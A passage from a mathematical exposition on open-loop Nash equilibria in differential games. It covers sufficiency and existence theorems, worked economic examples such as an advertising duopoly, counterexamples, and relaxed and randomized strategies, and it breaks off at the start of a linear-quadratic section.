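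The static game need not have an equilibrium, even when the running costs are quadratic. Suppose the controls can be any real numbers, with $f = u_1 + u_2$ and $L_i = \tfrac12 u_i^2 + u_1u_2$, so that increasing one player's control raises the other's marginal cost. Player 1's condition is $u_1 + u_2 = -\lambda_1$ and player 2's is $u_1 + u_2 = -\lambda_2$. No pair of controls satisfies both conditions if the costates differ, and infinitely many pairs do if they are equal.

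Bressan assumes that the static game has exactly one equilibrium for every time, state and pair of costates. A similar assumption is part of what Starr called a "normal" game, and he noted that it is relatively easy to check because no differential equation is involved. Bressan also gives conditions that guarantee it for two players. The controls must enter the dynamics linearly and the running costs separately:

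$$f = f_0(t,x) + M_1(t,x)\,u_1 + M_2(t,x)\,u_2, \qquad L_i = L_{i1}(t,x,u_1) + L_{i2}(t,x,u_2),$$

where $M_1$ and $M_2$ are matrices that vary continuously with $t$ and $x$. The sets $U_1$ and $U_2$ must be closed and convex, which means that they contain every value between any two of their members. The part of each player's running cost that depends on that player's own control, $L_{11}$ or $L_{22}$, must be strictly convex in the control, so that its graph always curves upward. Finally, each $U_i$ must be bounded, or else $L_{ii}$ must eventually grow faster than any linear function of the control.

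The proof is short. The only part of $H_i$ that involves $u_i$ is

$$L_{ii}(t,x,u_i) + \lambda_i\cdot M_i(t,x)\,u_i,$$

and the other player's control does not appear in it. The game therefore splits into two separate minimisations. Strict convexity means that each has at most one solution, and the last condition means that it has at least one. The same reasoning works for any number of players. In the example with no equilibrium, the term $u_1u_2$ breaks the condition on the running costs.

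These conditions ensure only that the controls are well defined once we know the state and the costates. The boundary value problem may still have several solutions or none.

### When the conditions are sufficient

Every open-loop equilibrium satisfies Pontryagin's conditions, but plans can satisfy them without being an equilibrium. Suppose that two players want to push a shared state as far from zero as they can, in either direction:

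$$\frac{dx}{dt} = u_1 + u_2, \qquad x(0)=0, \qquad T = 1, \qquad J_i = -x(1)^2 + \tfrac12\int_0^1 u_i^2\,dt.$$

The costates are constant and equal to $-2x(1)$, so each control is $2x(1)$. The state equation then gives $x(1) = 4x(1)$, so $x(1) = 0$ and both controls are zero. But if player 2 keeps a zero control and player 1 uses a constant control $a$, player 1's cost is $-a^2 + \tfrac12a^2 = -\tfrac12a^2$. This is negative for every nonzero $a$ and keeps falling as $|a|$ grows, so zero is not a best response. Any equilibrium would have to satisfy the conditions, and their only solution is not an equilibrium, so this game has none.

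Starr described a positive definite second derivative of $H_i$ in $u_i$ as sufficient for the control to be "at least locally minimizing". Where the first derivative is zero, this condition guarantees a local minimum of the Hamiltonian at each moment, but not of the total cost. In the example, the second derivative is 1 throughout, but even an arbitrarily small steady push lowers the total cost.

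Convexity rules out such cases. Suppose that $K_i$ is convex in $x$, that $H_i$ is convex jointly in $(x, u_i)$ when the others' controls and the costate have their equilibrium values, and that $U_i$ is a convex set. Let $u_i^*$ and $x^*$ satisfy Pontryagin's conditions, let $u_i$ be any other plan with state path $x$, and write $\Delta = x - x^*$. Since $L_i = H_i - \lambda_i\cdot dx/dt$ along any trajectory, the difference in cost is

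$$J_i(u_i) - J_i(u_i^*) = K_i(x(T)) - K_i(x^*(T)) + \int_0^T\Big(H_i - H_i^* - \lambda_i\cdot\frac{d\Delta}{dt}\Big)dt.$$

A convex function never lies below its tangent. For the terminal cost, this means that the first difference is at least $\nabla K_i(x^*(T))\cdot\Delta(T) = \lambda_i(T)\cdot\Delta(T)$. For the Hamiltonian, it means that

$$H_i - H_i^* \;\ge\; \frac{\partial H_i^*}{\partial x}\cdot\Delta + \frac{\partial H_i^*}{\partial u_i}\cdot(u_i - u_i^*).$$

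The last term cannot be negative, because $u_i^*$ minimises $H_i$ over a convex set, and the term before it equals $-(d\lambda_i/dt)\cdot\Delta$. So

$$J_i(u_i) - J_i(u_i^*) \;\ge\; \lambda_i(T)\cdot\Delta(T) - \int_0^T \frac{d}{dt}\big(\lambda_i\cdot\Delta\big)\,dt = \lambda_i(0)\cdot\Delta(0) = 0.$$

The final expression is zero because the two state paths start at the same point. No other plan gives player $i$ a lower cost, and if the assumptions hold for every player, the plans are an equilibrium.

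The shared-state example satisfies the convexity conditions, because $\tfrac12x^2$ is convex in $x$ and $\tfrac12u_i^2 + \lambda_i\sum_j u_j$ is convex in $(x,u_i)$. Its solution is therefore an equilibrium for every $N$ and $T$. It is the only equilibrium because the necessary conditions have no other solution.

The argument carries over to games with random disturbances. *Systemic Risk and Stochastic Games with Delay* (2016) contains a version for $N$ players with convex running and terminal costs, and *Nonzero-Sum Stochastic Differential Games for Controlled Convection-Diffusion SPDEs* (2026) contains one for two players whose state follows a partial differential equation. *Quantitative convergence for displacement monotone Mean Field Games of control* (2025) shows that the conditions are necessary under standard smoothness assumptions, but sufficient only under further ones. When both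 sets of assumptions hold, finding an equilibrium is equivalent to solving the equations, and *Turnpike Estimates and Limiting Behavior for N-Player Differential Games under Displacement Monotonicity* (2026) relies on this equivalence.

If $f$ is linear in the state and the player's own control, a running cost that is jointly convex in them makes $H_i$ jointly convex for any costate $\lambda_i$. If $f$ is nonlinear, the curvature of the term $\lambda_i\cdot f$ in $H_i$ depends on the sign of the costate. Bressan calls conditions of this type very restrictive.

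A weaker test, due to the economist Kenneth Arrow, sometimes works when joint convexity fails. It replaces $H_i$ with its minimum over $u_i$, viewed as a function of the state. If this function and $K_i$ are both convex in $x$, the conditions are again sufficient. Calogero states both tests without any condition on the terminal cost, but both need it to be convex. In the game of pushing away from zero, the Hamiltonians are jointly convex, and the only condition that fails is convexity of the terminal costs.

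### Workers and capitalists

Calogero applies Arrow's test to a model that he credits to Lancaster. An economy has capital $k$ and produces $k$ per unit of time. Workers choose their share $u$ of production, between fixed limits $a$ and $b$. Capitalists invest a fraction $v$ of the rest and consume the remainder, so capital grows at the rate $dk/dt = v(1-u)k$. Each side wants to maximize its own total consumption up to time $T$ and puts no value on capital after that.

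As extra capital lowers both costs, it is convenient to write $p_i = -\lambda_i$ for the value of a unit of capital to workers ($i = 1$) and to capitalists ($i = 2$). The costate equations become

$$\frac{dp_1}{dt} = -u - p_1v(1-u), \qquad \frac{dp_2}{dt} = -(1-u)(1 - v + p_2v), \qquad p_1(T) = p_2(T) = 0.$$

Each player's Hamiltonian is linear in that player's own control, so the best choice is generally the control's lower or upper limit. Capitalists invest everything when $p_2 > 1$ and nothing when $p_2 < 1$. Workers take the smallest share when $p_1v > 1$ and the largest when $p_1v < 1$.

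None of these equations contains $k$. Dockner and colleagues call such games *state-separable*. Here the final prices do not depend on $k$ either, so we can solve for the prices and controls backward from $T$ and find the capital afterward.

Take $a = 0.4$, $b = 0.6$ and $T = 10$. Near the end, capital is worth little, so capitalists consume everything and workers take 60%. As we move backward from $T$, $p_2$ rises by 0.4 per unit of time and reaches 1 at $t = 7.5$, so capitalists invest everything before then. At $t = 7.5$, $p_1$ is 1.5, and it is higher earlier, so workers accept only 40% before then. Both sides switch at the same time because, once capitalists stop investing, workers have no reason to leave them more than the minimum.

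The Hamiltonians contain products such as $uk$ and are not jointly convex in the control and the state. But minimising each one over the player's own control leaves $k$ times a function of time. This is linear in $k$ and therefore convex. There is no terminal cost, so Arrow's test applies and the plans are an equilibrium.

### Two firms that advertise

Bressan's main example of a nonlinear game is a duopoly in which two firms compete for customers. Firm 1 has a share $x$ of the market and firm 2 has the rest, $1-x$. Each firm's advertising effort $u_i \ge 0$ wins over the other's customers:

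$$\frac{dx}{dt} = (1-x)\,u_1 - x\,u_2, \qquad x(0) = x_0.$$

Firm $i$ earns $a_i$ per unit of time for each unit of market share, pays $\tfrac12c_iu_i^2$ for advertising, and values its final share at $S_i$ per unit, where all these constants are positive. As costs, these are

$$J_1 = -S_1\,x(T) + \int_0^T\big(\tfrac12c_1u_1^2 - a_1x\big)dt,$$

$$J_2 = -S_2\,(1-x(T)) + \int_0^T\big(\tfrac12c_2u_2^2 - a_2(1-x)\big)dt.$$

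The system printed in Bressan's paper has inconsistent signs and a missing factor. One of these errors makes firm 2's advertising increase firm 1's share. Rederiving the equations from the model is therefore safer.

The Hamiltonians are

$$H_1 = \tfrac12c_1u_1^2 - a_1x + \lambda_1\big[(1-x)u_1 - xu_2\big],$$

$$H_2 = \tfrac12c_2u_2^2 - a_2(1-x) + \lambda_2\big[(1-x)u_1 - xu_2\big].$$

A larger $x$ is good for firm 1 and bad for firm 2, so $\lambda_1$ is negative and $\lambda_2$ is positive. Let $p_1 = -\lambda_1$ and $p_2 = \lambda_2$, so that each $p_i$ is the value to firm $i$ of a larger share for itself. Minimising each Hamiltonian over the firm's own control gives

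$$u_1 = \frac{p_1(1-x)}{c_1}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{p_2\,x}{c_2}.$$

A firm advertises more when customers are more valuable to it, when advertising is cheaper, and when the rival has more customers to lose. The costate equations become

$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = p_i(u_1+u_2) - a_i, \qquad p_i(T) = S_i, \qquad i = 1, 2.$$

Working backward from $T$, the value of an extra customer builds up through the earnings $a_i$. The other term reduces it, because a gain in market share does not last: extra customers are exposed to the rival's advertising, and the firm has fewer of the rival's customers left to win. Substituting the controls gives three nonlinear equations, with one condition at the start and two at the end:

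$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{p_1(1-x)^2}{c_1} - \frac{p_2x^2}{c_2}, \qquad \frac{dp_i}{dt} = p_i\left[\frac{p_1(1-x)}{c_1} + \frac{p_2x}{c_2}\right] - a_i.$$

If the firms have the same constants $a$, $c$ and $S$, the system has a simple solution. Setting $p_1 = p_2 = p$ makes the bracket equal to $p/c$ whatever the market share is, and leaves

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \frac{p^2}{c} - a, \qquad p(T) = S, \qquad \frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{p}{c}(1-2x).$$

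We can solve the first equation backward from $T$ and then the last one forward from $x_0$. With $a = c = S = 1$, the price is always 1 and

$$x(t) = \tfrac12 + (x_0 - \tfrac12)\,e^{-2t}, \qquad u_1 = 1 - x, \qquad u_2 = x.$$

If firm 1 starts with 20% of the market, it advertises at 0.8 while its rival advertises at 0.2. Firm 1's share reaches 39% at $t = 0.5$ and 46% at $t = 1$. If the firms start with equal shares, each advertises at ½ and pays ⅛ per unit of time, and their shares never change. As in the tug-of-war, they would have the same shares if neither made any effort.

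The terminal value matters mainly near the end. Suppose that the game is long and the firms start equal. If they put no value on their final shares, so that $S = 0$, the price is $\tanh(T-t)$ and advertising falls from about ½ to zero as $t$ approaches $T$. If $S = 2$, advertising rises to 1 instead. Two units of time before the end, however, advertising is 0.48 in the first case and 0.51 in the second.

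Neither of the standard tests can confirm that these plans are an equilibrium. The product $xu_1$ in $H_1$ rules out joint convexity, and minimising $H_1$ over $u_1$ leaves the term $-\lambda_1^2(1-x)^2/(2c_1)$, which curves the wrong way for Arrow's test. But we can check firm 1's cost directly. Let $y = 1-x$ be the rival's share, so that $dy/dt = -(u_1+u_2)\,y + u_2$. Its solution is

$$y(t) = y(0)\,e^{-\int_0^t(u_1+u_2)\,dr} + \int_0^t u_2(s)\,e^{-\int_s^t(u_1+u_2)\,dr}\,ds.$$

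With firm 2's plan fixed, each exponential is convex in firm 1's whole plan $u_1(\cdot)$ and has a nonnegative weight, so the rival's share at every moment is also convex in $u_1(\cdot)$. Firm 1's cost is the sum of a constant, positive multiples of that share and the quadratic cost of advertising, so it is convex too. A plan that no small change improves to first order is therefore a global minimum. The same argument works for firm 2, so any solution of the boundary value problem is an equilibrium, even if the firms differ. In that case, though, the two prices generally depend on each other and on the market share, and finding a solution usually requires a computer.

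## When is an equilibrium certain to exist?

Finding an equilibrium usually means solving a boundary value problem by computer, and if the computer finds no solution, we do not know whether one exists. An existence theorem answers this question in advance. It does not calculate the equilibrium, but shows that the best-response map must have a fixed point. The basic theorem for open-loop games has these assumptions:

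- Each player's set of control values $U_i$ is closed, bounded and convex.
- The dynamics are linear in the state and the controls: $dx/dt = A(t)x + B_1(t)u_1 + \dots + B_N(t)u_N$, where the matrices are bounded.
- The running cost $L_i(t,x,u_i)$ is continuous, and convex jointly in $x$ and $u_i$. The terminal cost $K_i(x)$ is continuous and convex.

The game then has at least one open-loop equilibrium for any initial state and horizon, and it may have several. This remains true if player $i$'s running cost includes a separate term that depends only on the other players' controls, because player $i$ cannot change that term.

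### Why a fixed point must exist

Suppose two players each choose a number between 0 and 1. If player 1 chooses $a$, player 2 has a best response to $a$, and player 1 has a best response to that, which we call $r(a)$. If $r$ is continuous, its graph crosses the unit square from left to right without a break, starting on or above the diagonal and ending on or below it. The graph must therefore meet the diagonal at some point, where $r(a) = a$. This $a$ and player 2's best response to it form an equilibrium.

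If the best response jumps, its graph can skip over the diagonal. Seierstad (2011), in *Pareto Improvements of Nash Equilibria in Differential Games*, gives the example $yx^2 - x^3$, written here as a cost. The player chooses $x$ between −1 and 1, and $y$ is a positive number that depends on the other players. The best choice is $x = 1$ when $y < 1$ and $x = 0$ when $y > 1$. At $y = 1$ both are best responses, with cost 0, but $x = ½$ has cost ⅛.

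Kakutani's fixed-point theorem allows best responses to jump from one point to another, as long as every point between them is also a best response at the jump. Let $C$ be a closed, bounded and convex set in a finite-dimensional space, and let $B$ assign to each point $u$ of $C$ a nonempty convex subset $B(u)$ of $C$. Suppose also that $B$ has a *closed graph*, meaning that if $u^n$ converges to $u$, $v^n$ converges to $v$, and each $v^n$ belongs to $B(u^n)$, then $v$ belongs to $B(u)$. Then some $u^*$ belongs to $B(u^*)$. *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) uses this theorem to prove that equilibria exist in games with finitely many choices when players may randomize. Bressan uses it for static games in which each player chooses a point in a compact convex set and has a cost that is convex in that choice.

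A plan is a function of time, so finitely many numbers cannot describe it. Ky Fan and Irving Glicksberg extended Kakutani's theorem to infinite-dimensional spaces in 1952, but we still have to show that plans and best responses have the properties their theorem requires.

### The proof for plans

Linear dynamics make the state a linear function of the plans, apart from a fixed term due to the initial state:

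$$x(t) = \Phi(t,0)\,x_0 + \sum_j \int_0^t \Phi(t,s)\,B_j(s)\,u_j(s)\,ds,$$

where the matrix $\Phi(t,s)$ shows how a displacement at time $s$ carries over to time $t$. If player $i$ averages two plans while the others keep theirs, the new state path is therefore the average of the two old paths. Since $L_i$ and $K_i$ are convex, the average plan costs no more than the average of the two costs. In other words, $J_i$ is convex in player $i$'s own plan.

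The set of best responses is therefore convex. If two plans both have the lowest possible cost $m$, any weighted average of them has cost at most $m$. Since no plan has a cost below $m$, the average is also a best response.

The next requirement is compactness, meaning that every sequence of plans has a subsequence that converges to a plan in the same set. The set of plans is not compact if convergence means that the plans themselves get closer together. Let $u^n$ be a plan that switches between 1 and −1 at equal intervals, with the frequency doubling each time $n$ rises by one. Any two of these plans differ by 2 for half of the time, so no subsequence converges.

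But the effect of these plans on the state does settle down as the switching gets faster, because the pushes up and down cancel. *Weak convergence* describes this behavior. Plans $u^n$ converge weakly to $u$ if $\int g\cdot u^n\,dt$ converges to $\int g\cdot u\,dt$ for every square-integrable function $g$. For bounded plans, this means that the average of $u^n$ over every time interval converges to the average of $u$. The fast-switching plans converge weakly to zero.

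Plans with values in a closed, bounded and convex set form a weakly compact set. Boundedness ensures that a weakly convergent subsequence exists, and convexity keeps the limit's values in the allowed set, because an average of allowed values is allowed. If the only allowed values were 1 and −1, the limit of the switching plans would not be allowed. Abalo and Kostreva (2002) prove weak compactness for controls that lie between zero and an upper bound that can vary over time in *Existence Theory for Games of Pricing and Technology*.

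In the formula for the state, each plan is multiplied by a fixed function and integrated. So when plans converge weakly, the state converges at every time, and so do any costs that depend only on the state.

The cost of a player's own control need not converge. The effort cost $\tfrac12\int_0^1 (u^n)^2\,dt$ is ½ for every switching plan, but zero for their limit. Convexity ensures that the error can only go in this direction: the cost of the limit is never higher than the costs that the sequence approaches. This property, called *lower semicontinuity*, has two uses. It shows that a best response exists, because a sequence of plans whose costs approach the lowest possible value has a weak limit that attains it. It also shows that the best-response map has a closed graph. Suppose that the others' plans $u_{-i}^n$ converge weakly to $u_{-i}$, and that player $i$'s best responses $v_i^n$ converge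 weakly to $v_i$. For any other plan $w$,

$$J_i(v_i, u_{-i}) \;\le\; \liminf_{n\to\infty} J_i(v_i^n, u_{-i}^n) \;\le\; \lim_{n\to\infty} J_i(w, u_{-i}^n) \;=\; J_i(w, u_{-i}).$$

The first inequality follows from lower semicontinuity, where "liminf" is the lowest value that the costs keep coming close to. The second holds because $v_i^n$ is a best response to $u_{-i}^n$. The equality holds because $w$ is fixed, so the others' plans affect the cost only through the state. Therefore $v_i$ is a best response to $u_{-i}$, and the infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem gives an equilibrium.

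The assumptions are sufficient but not necessary. The game where two players push a shared state away from zero, each with cost $-x(1)^2 + \tfrac12\int_0^1 u_i^2\,dt$, has no equilibrium when the controls can be any real numbers. If each control must lie between −1 and 1, both players pushing at 1 throughout is an equilibrium, and so is both pushing at −1. The costs are still not convex, but the bounds stop the players from pushing harder and harder.

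### When controls multiply each other

The proof needs the other players' controls to affect player $i$ only through the state, or through terms that player $i$ cannot change. A term such as $u_1u_2$ in the running cost can break the proof. If both players use the same plan, switching between $1$ and $-1$, the product is always 1. As the switching gets faster, each plan converges weakly to zero, so the product of the limits is zero. A cost that contains $-u_1u_2$ can therefore jump up in the limit, in which case it is not lower semicontinuous. A product in the dynamics causes the same problem. If $dx/dt = u_1u_2$ and $x(0) = 0$, the state reaches 1 at time 1 however fast the players switch, but it stays at zero under the limiting controls.

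Products of this kind are common in economics. In Abalo and Kostreva's model, firms choose prices and buy new technology, and a firm's revenue is its price times a demand that depends on its rivals' prices. They argue that each firm has one best response, and conclude that the best response is continuous with respect to weak convergence. This does not follow, so the proof has a gap, though the theorem may still be true. For example, a firm with no production costs, demand $1 - p_1 + p_2$, and a price cap of 0.75 has a best price of $(1+p_2)/2$ or the cap, whichever is lower. If the rival's price switches quickly between 0 and 1, the firm's best price switches between 0.5 and 0.75 and averages 0.625. But the weak limit of the rival's plan is a steady price of 0.5, to which the best response is 0.75.

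Some products are harmless. In terms of the Nikaido–Isoda function $\Psi$, the total that players could save by switching separately from $u_i$ to $v_i$ is

$$\Psi(u,u) - \Psi(u,v) = \sum_{i=1}^N \big[J_i(u) - J_i(v_i, u_{-i})\big].$$

The largest possible saving is zero at an equilibrium and positive everywhere else, so we can look for an equilibrium by choosing $u$ to minimize it. In *N-Person Differential Games Part II*, Chen, Mills and colleagues (1983) formulate the problem this way for linear dynamics, with a separate state path for each player's deviation.

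Suppose each player's cost is convex in that player's own plan and the plans form a compact set. Then an equilibrium exists if the sum of all the costs is lower semicontinuous and each player's cost is continuous in the others' plans when that player's own plan is fixed. For example, if player 1's cost contains $u_1u_2$ and player 2's contains $-u_1u_2$, the products cancel in the sum. With player 1's plan fixed, the integral of the product is also continuous in player 2's plan, because $u_1$ is then a fixed function. *On Noncooperative Nonlinear Differential Games* (Roubíček, 1999) uses this cancellation to allow a general term in both controls, provided that it enters the two costs with opposite signs.

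### Weaker assumptions

The theory grew from the linear case. Pravin Varaiya studied $N$-player games with linear dynamics in 1970, and Abalo and Kostreva describe their techniques as similar to his. In 1971, Lukes and Russell studied games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. When the controls in these games are unbounded, the plans no longer form a weakly compact set, and convexity alone does not guarantee an equilibrium, which can fail to exist at particular horizons. In *Minimax methods for open-loop equilibria in N-person differential games. Part I*, Chen, Zheng and Zhou (1986) strengthened Lukes and Russell's results and found that existence and uniqueness both depend entirely on whether one linear operator, the "decision operator", has an inverse.

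Scalzo (1974) studied linear-quadratic games in which each player's controls must lie in a closed, bounded and convex set. This constraint restores compactness, so the basic theorem applies for every horizon. Vidyasagar (1976), in *A new approach to N-person, nonzero-sum, linear differential games*, used a theorem of Fan to show that when the dynamics are linear, the costs need only be convex, not necessarily quadratic. Some limit on the size of the plans is still necessary, because some linear-quadratic games have no equilibrium without one. For compact convex constraints, Chen and colleagues proved existence under a much weaker convexity assumption, and they also obtained some results for noncompact constraints.

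An equilibrium can be certain to exist even when costs are discontinuous. For example, a polluter might owe a fixed fine if the final level of pollution passes a limit, so a tiny change in its plan could add a large amount to its cost. In 1999, Philip Reny introduced a condition called *better-reply security* for such cases. Suppose that a combination of plans $u$ is not an equilibrium, and consider any list of costs that the players approach as their plans approach $u$. Some player must then have a plan that keeps its cost below its number in the list by a definite margin, even if the others depart slightly from $u$. Here "approach" and "slightly" are meant in the weak sense. This condition guarantees an equilibrium in some differential games, provided that the plan sets are compact and convex and that the set of a player's own plans that keep its cost below any given level is convex.

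### A game with no equilibrium

Without some such convexity, a game can have no equilibrium even when its dynamics are linear and its controls are bounded. Two players move along a line for one unit of time, starting from the same point:

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = u_1, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = u_2, \qquad y(0) = z(0) = 0, \qquad -1 \le u_i \le 1.$$

Player 1 wants the final positions to be equal, and player 2 wants them to be far apart:

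$$J_1 = (y(1) - z(1))^2, \qquad J_2 = -(y(1) - z(1))^2.$$

Each player can reach any position between −1 and 1. Player 1's best response is to finish exactly where player 2 does. Player 2's best response is to finish at −1 if player 1 finishes to the right of the starting point, and at 1 if player 1 finishes to the left. If player 1 finishes at zero, both ends are equally good for player 2. Player 2 therefore never wants to finish in the same place as player 1, so no pair of plans is an equilibrium.

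The convexity assumption fails for player 2's cost. When player 1 finishes at zero, moving steadily right and moving steadily left are both best responses for player 2, but the average of these plans is to stand still, which is player 2's worst response. The game is a continuous version of matching pennies, in which one player wants two coins to match and the other wants them to differ. If player 2 had to announce a final position first, player 1 could match it and have a cost of 0. If player 1 had to announce first, the best choice would be zero, which would give player 1 a cost of 1.

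### Two ways to randomize

A *relaxed control* assigns a probability distribution over control values to each moment. It represents the limit of very fast switching and can be optimal when no ordinary control is. Suppose a single player controls $dx/dt = u$ from $x(0) = 0$, where $u$ can only be 1 or −1, and wants to minimize the cost $\int_0^1 x^2\,dt$. If the control alternates between 1 and −1 for $n$ equal cycles, the state rises to $1/(2n)$ and returns to zero in each cycle, so the cost is $1/(12n^2)$. Faster switching lowers the cost, but no ordinary control brings it to zero, because the state must move. The relaxed control that always gives each value probability one-half keeps the state at zero, so its cost is zero.

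With relaxed controls, the set of control values no longer has to be convex, and each player's control can enter the dynamics and that player's running cost nonlinearly. This works because the control terms become averages over a probability distribution, which are linear in the probabilities. Roubíček notes that if the dynamics are also linear in the state, running costs that are convex in the state are enough for an equilibrium to exist.

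Relaxed controls do not create an equilibrium in the game with two players on the line. Any relaxed control has an average velocity between −1 and 1 at every moment, and the player's path depends only on this average. For example, switching equally between left and right leaves player 2 at the starting point. The possible final positions and their costs are therefore the same as before.

What does help is to randomize once, before the game, over whole plans. Let player 2 toss a fair coin and go right at full speed for heads or left at full speed for tails. Player 1 does not see the result. If player 1 finishes at $a$, the expected cost is

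$$\tfrac12(a-1)^2 + \tfrac12(a+1)^2 = a^2 + 1,$$

so the best plan is to finish at zero, for example by standing still. If player 1 does this, both of player 2's plans cost −1, and no other plan costs less. Neither player can therefore gain by changing strategy. The expected costs are 1 for player 1 and −1 for player 2. With a relaxed control, the chances at different moments cancel. Here the result of one coin toss lasts for the whole game.

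Bressan proves that a game has an equilibrium in randomized strategies if the players' strategy sets are compact metric spaces and their payoffs are continuous. For each player, he chooses a sequence of strategies that comes arbitrarily close to every possible strategy. If each player may use only the first $n$ strategies, the game is finite. Expected payoffs are linear in a player's own probabilities, so Kakutani's theorem gives an equilibrium. As $n$ grows, a subsequence of these equilibria converges, and because payoffs are continuous, no player can gain by deviating from the limit.

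The theorem applies directly to the players on the line, since their costs depend only on their final positions, which are continuous under weak convergence. A quadratic effort cost is not continuous under weak convergence, so in general we must combine the two ways of randomizing. Roubíček shows that relaxed controls form a compact set, and that costs are continuous on this set if no term contains both players' controls. The theorem then gives an equilibrium in probability distributions over relaxed controls. This requires no convexity and allows nonlinear dynamics, but the players must be willing to choose their plans at random and judge them by expected cost.

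### The obstacle of nonlinear dynamics

If the dynamics are nonlinear in the state, the average of two plans no longer produces the average of their state paths. A convex terminal cost can then be nonconvex as a function of the player's plan. The game on the line shows how little the form of the costs may reveal. Add a third component $w$ to the state, with

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = 2(y-z)(u_1-u_2), \qquad w(0) = 0.$$

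The right-hand side is the rate of change of $(y-z)^2$, so $w(1) = (y(1)-z(1))^2$. We can write the same game with $J_1 = w(1)$ and $J_2 = -w(1)$. These costs are linear, and therefore convex, in the state, and the dynamics are linear in the controls for any fixed state. The game still has no equilibrium, because the curvature that was in the costs is now in the dynamics.

In general, Roubíček noted, existence theorems could treat only dynamics that are linear in the state. The one exception he knew of was a special game governed by a partial differential equation, which Lenhart, Protopopescu and Stojanovic studied in 1993. He found a way to measure how much nonlinearity the costs can tolerate. His game has two players, running costs only, and dynamics in which the state and the controls enter separately:

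$$\frac{dx}{dt} = G(t,x) + H_1(t,u_1) + H_2(t,u_2).$$

Let $g_i(t,x)$ be the part of player $i$'s running cost that depends on the state. It must curve upward at least as strongly as a quadratic function with coefficient $c_i(t)$:

$$g_i(t,\tilde x) - g_i(t,x) - g_i'(t,x)(\tilde x - x) \;\ge\; c_i(t)\,|\tilde x - x|^2,$$

where the prime means a derivative in the state. If the state can never leave the ball $|x| \le R$, the condition for an equilibrium in relaxed controls is that, for each player,

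$$c_i(t) \;\ge\; \tfrac12\, b_i(t)\, e^{B(t)} \sup_{|x|\le R} |G''(t,x)|,$$

$$b_i(t) = \int_t^T \sup_{|x|\le R}|g_i'(s,x)|\,ds, \qquad B(t) = \int_t^T \sup_{|x|\le R}|G'(s,x)|\,ds.$$

The condition requires the curvature of a player's running cost to be at least the curvature of the dynamics multiplied by an upper bound on the size of the costate, which measures how a small change in the state affects the player's remaining cost. This bound is $b_i(t)e^{B(t)}$, where $b_i$ adds up the steepest possible slopes of the remaining running cost and $e^{B}$ allows for the growth of a small displacement in the state. When player $i$ changes plan, the nonlinear dynamics add an error to the linear estimate of the change in cost. This error is at most half the bound times $|G''|$ times the square of the change in the state. If the running cost curves upward by at least as much, $J_i$ is convex in player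 $i$'s relaxed plan, and the fixed-point theorem applies. With linear dynamics, $G'' = 0$ and ordinary convexity is enough.

To see how strict the condition is, consider a tug-of-war with running costs:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \varepsilon\sin x + u_1 + u_2, \qquad x(0) = 0, \qquad |u_i| \le \tfrac12.$$

The running cost is $\tfrac12 q(x-1)^2$ for player 1 and $\tfrac12 q(x+1)^2$ for player 2, plus a cost of effort for each. Bounding the state by $R = (e^{\varepsilon T}-1)/\varepsilon$, we find that the condition holds up to about $\varepsilon = 0.34$ if $T = 1$, but only up to about 0.12 if $T = 2$, because a displacement has more time to grow and affect later costs in a longer game. The value of $q$ makes no difference, because a larger $q$ increases the curvature of the costs and the marginal cost of a displacement by the same factor. The condition therefore requires each player's cost to be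 strongly curved relative to its slope.

Roubíček shows that ordinary plans can approach an equilibrium in relaxed controls by switching faster and faster. If no term contains both players' controls, the game therefore has an ε-equilibrium in ordinary plans for every $\varepsilon > 0$, even if it has no exact one.

### Nonlinear games that pass

Some curvature in the dynamics benefits the players, although under the condition all of it counts as harmful. In Seierstad's example of two countries, each country's output rises with its own capital, but at a decreasing rate, and whatever it does not consume adds to its capital. If a country averages two consumption plans while the other's capital follows a given path, it ends up with at least the average of the two capital paths. More capital is never a disadvantage, so averaging does no harm, and an equilibrium exists by Kakutani's theorem.

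Seierstad treats the rate of change of capital as the control, so when one country deviates, the other's capital path stays fixed and its consumption adjusts. This is therefore not quite an equilibrium in consumption plans. If the countries committed to consumption plans instead, a deviation by one would change the other country's capital whenever that country's output depended on its neighbour's capital.

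The game between the two firms that advertise also has an equilibrium if we set an upper limit on each firm's advertising. Neither the basic theorem nor Roubíček's covers this game, because the equation for the market shares, $dx/dt = (1-x)u_1 - xu_2$, contains products of the state and the controls. But the proof of the basic theorem works without change, because each firm's cost is convex in its own plan, as we found by solving for the rival's market share, and the market shares still converge when the plans converge weakly, since no term contains both firms' controls.

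We can now remove the limits. The value $p_i$ that firm $i$ puts on market share satisfies $dp_i/dt = p_i(u_1+u_2) - a_i$ and ends at $S_i$. It stays positive, so it never exceeds $S_i + a_iT$, and the firm never wants to advertise at more than $(S_i + a_iT)/c_i$. Limits higher than this don't affect the equilibrium plans, which therefore satisfy Pontryagin's conditions for the game without limits. Since each firm's cost is convex in its own plan, the plans are also an equilibrium of that game. The duopoly therefore has an open-loop equilibrium for every horizon and initial market share, even when the two firms have different costs and earnings.

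## What can be settled exactly when dynamics are linear and costs quadratic?

A *linear-quadratic game* has dynamics linear in the state and controls, and costs quadratic in them. In such a game, whether every initial state has exactly one equilibrium depends on whether a single matrix is invertible. Engwerda (2006), in *Algorithms for computing Nash equilibria in deterministic LQ games*, writes that these games are popular because they can be solved, at least to some extent, and because they arise naturally when players want to limit the cost of small disturbances to a nonlinear system that they already control optimally.

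Let the state $x$ have $n$ components, and write the game as

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = Ax + B_1u_1 + \dots + B_Nu_N, \qquad x(0) = x_0,$$

$$J_i = \tfrac12\,x(T)^\top G_i\,x(T) + \tfrac12\int_0^T\big(x^\top Q_i\,x + u_i^\top R_i\,u_i\big)\,dt,$$

where $\top$ denotes the transpose. The matrix $A$ describes how the system moves when nobody acts, and $B_i$ describes how player $i$'s control moves it. The symmetric matrices $G_i$, $Q_i$ and $R_i$ are player $i$'s weights on the final state, the state along the way and effort. Every nonzero control has a positive effort cost, and the controls have no upper or lower limits. Unless stated otherwise, we also assume that $G_i$ and $Q_i$ never give a negative cost.

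This form also covers some games that seem not to fit it. A player's cost may include the other players' effort without changing the player's best response. Targets other than zero, as in the tug-of-war, add constants to the equations but don't change the test for a unique equilibrium. If players discount future costs at a rate $r$, multiplying the state and the controls by $e^{-rt/2}$ turns the game into an undiscounted one with $A - \tfrac12 rI$ in place of $A$, where $I$ is the identity matrix.

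### The costate as a matrix times the state

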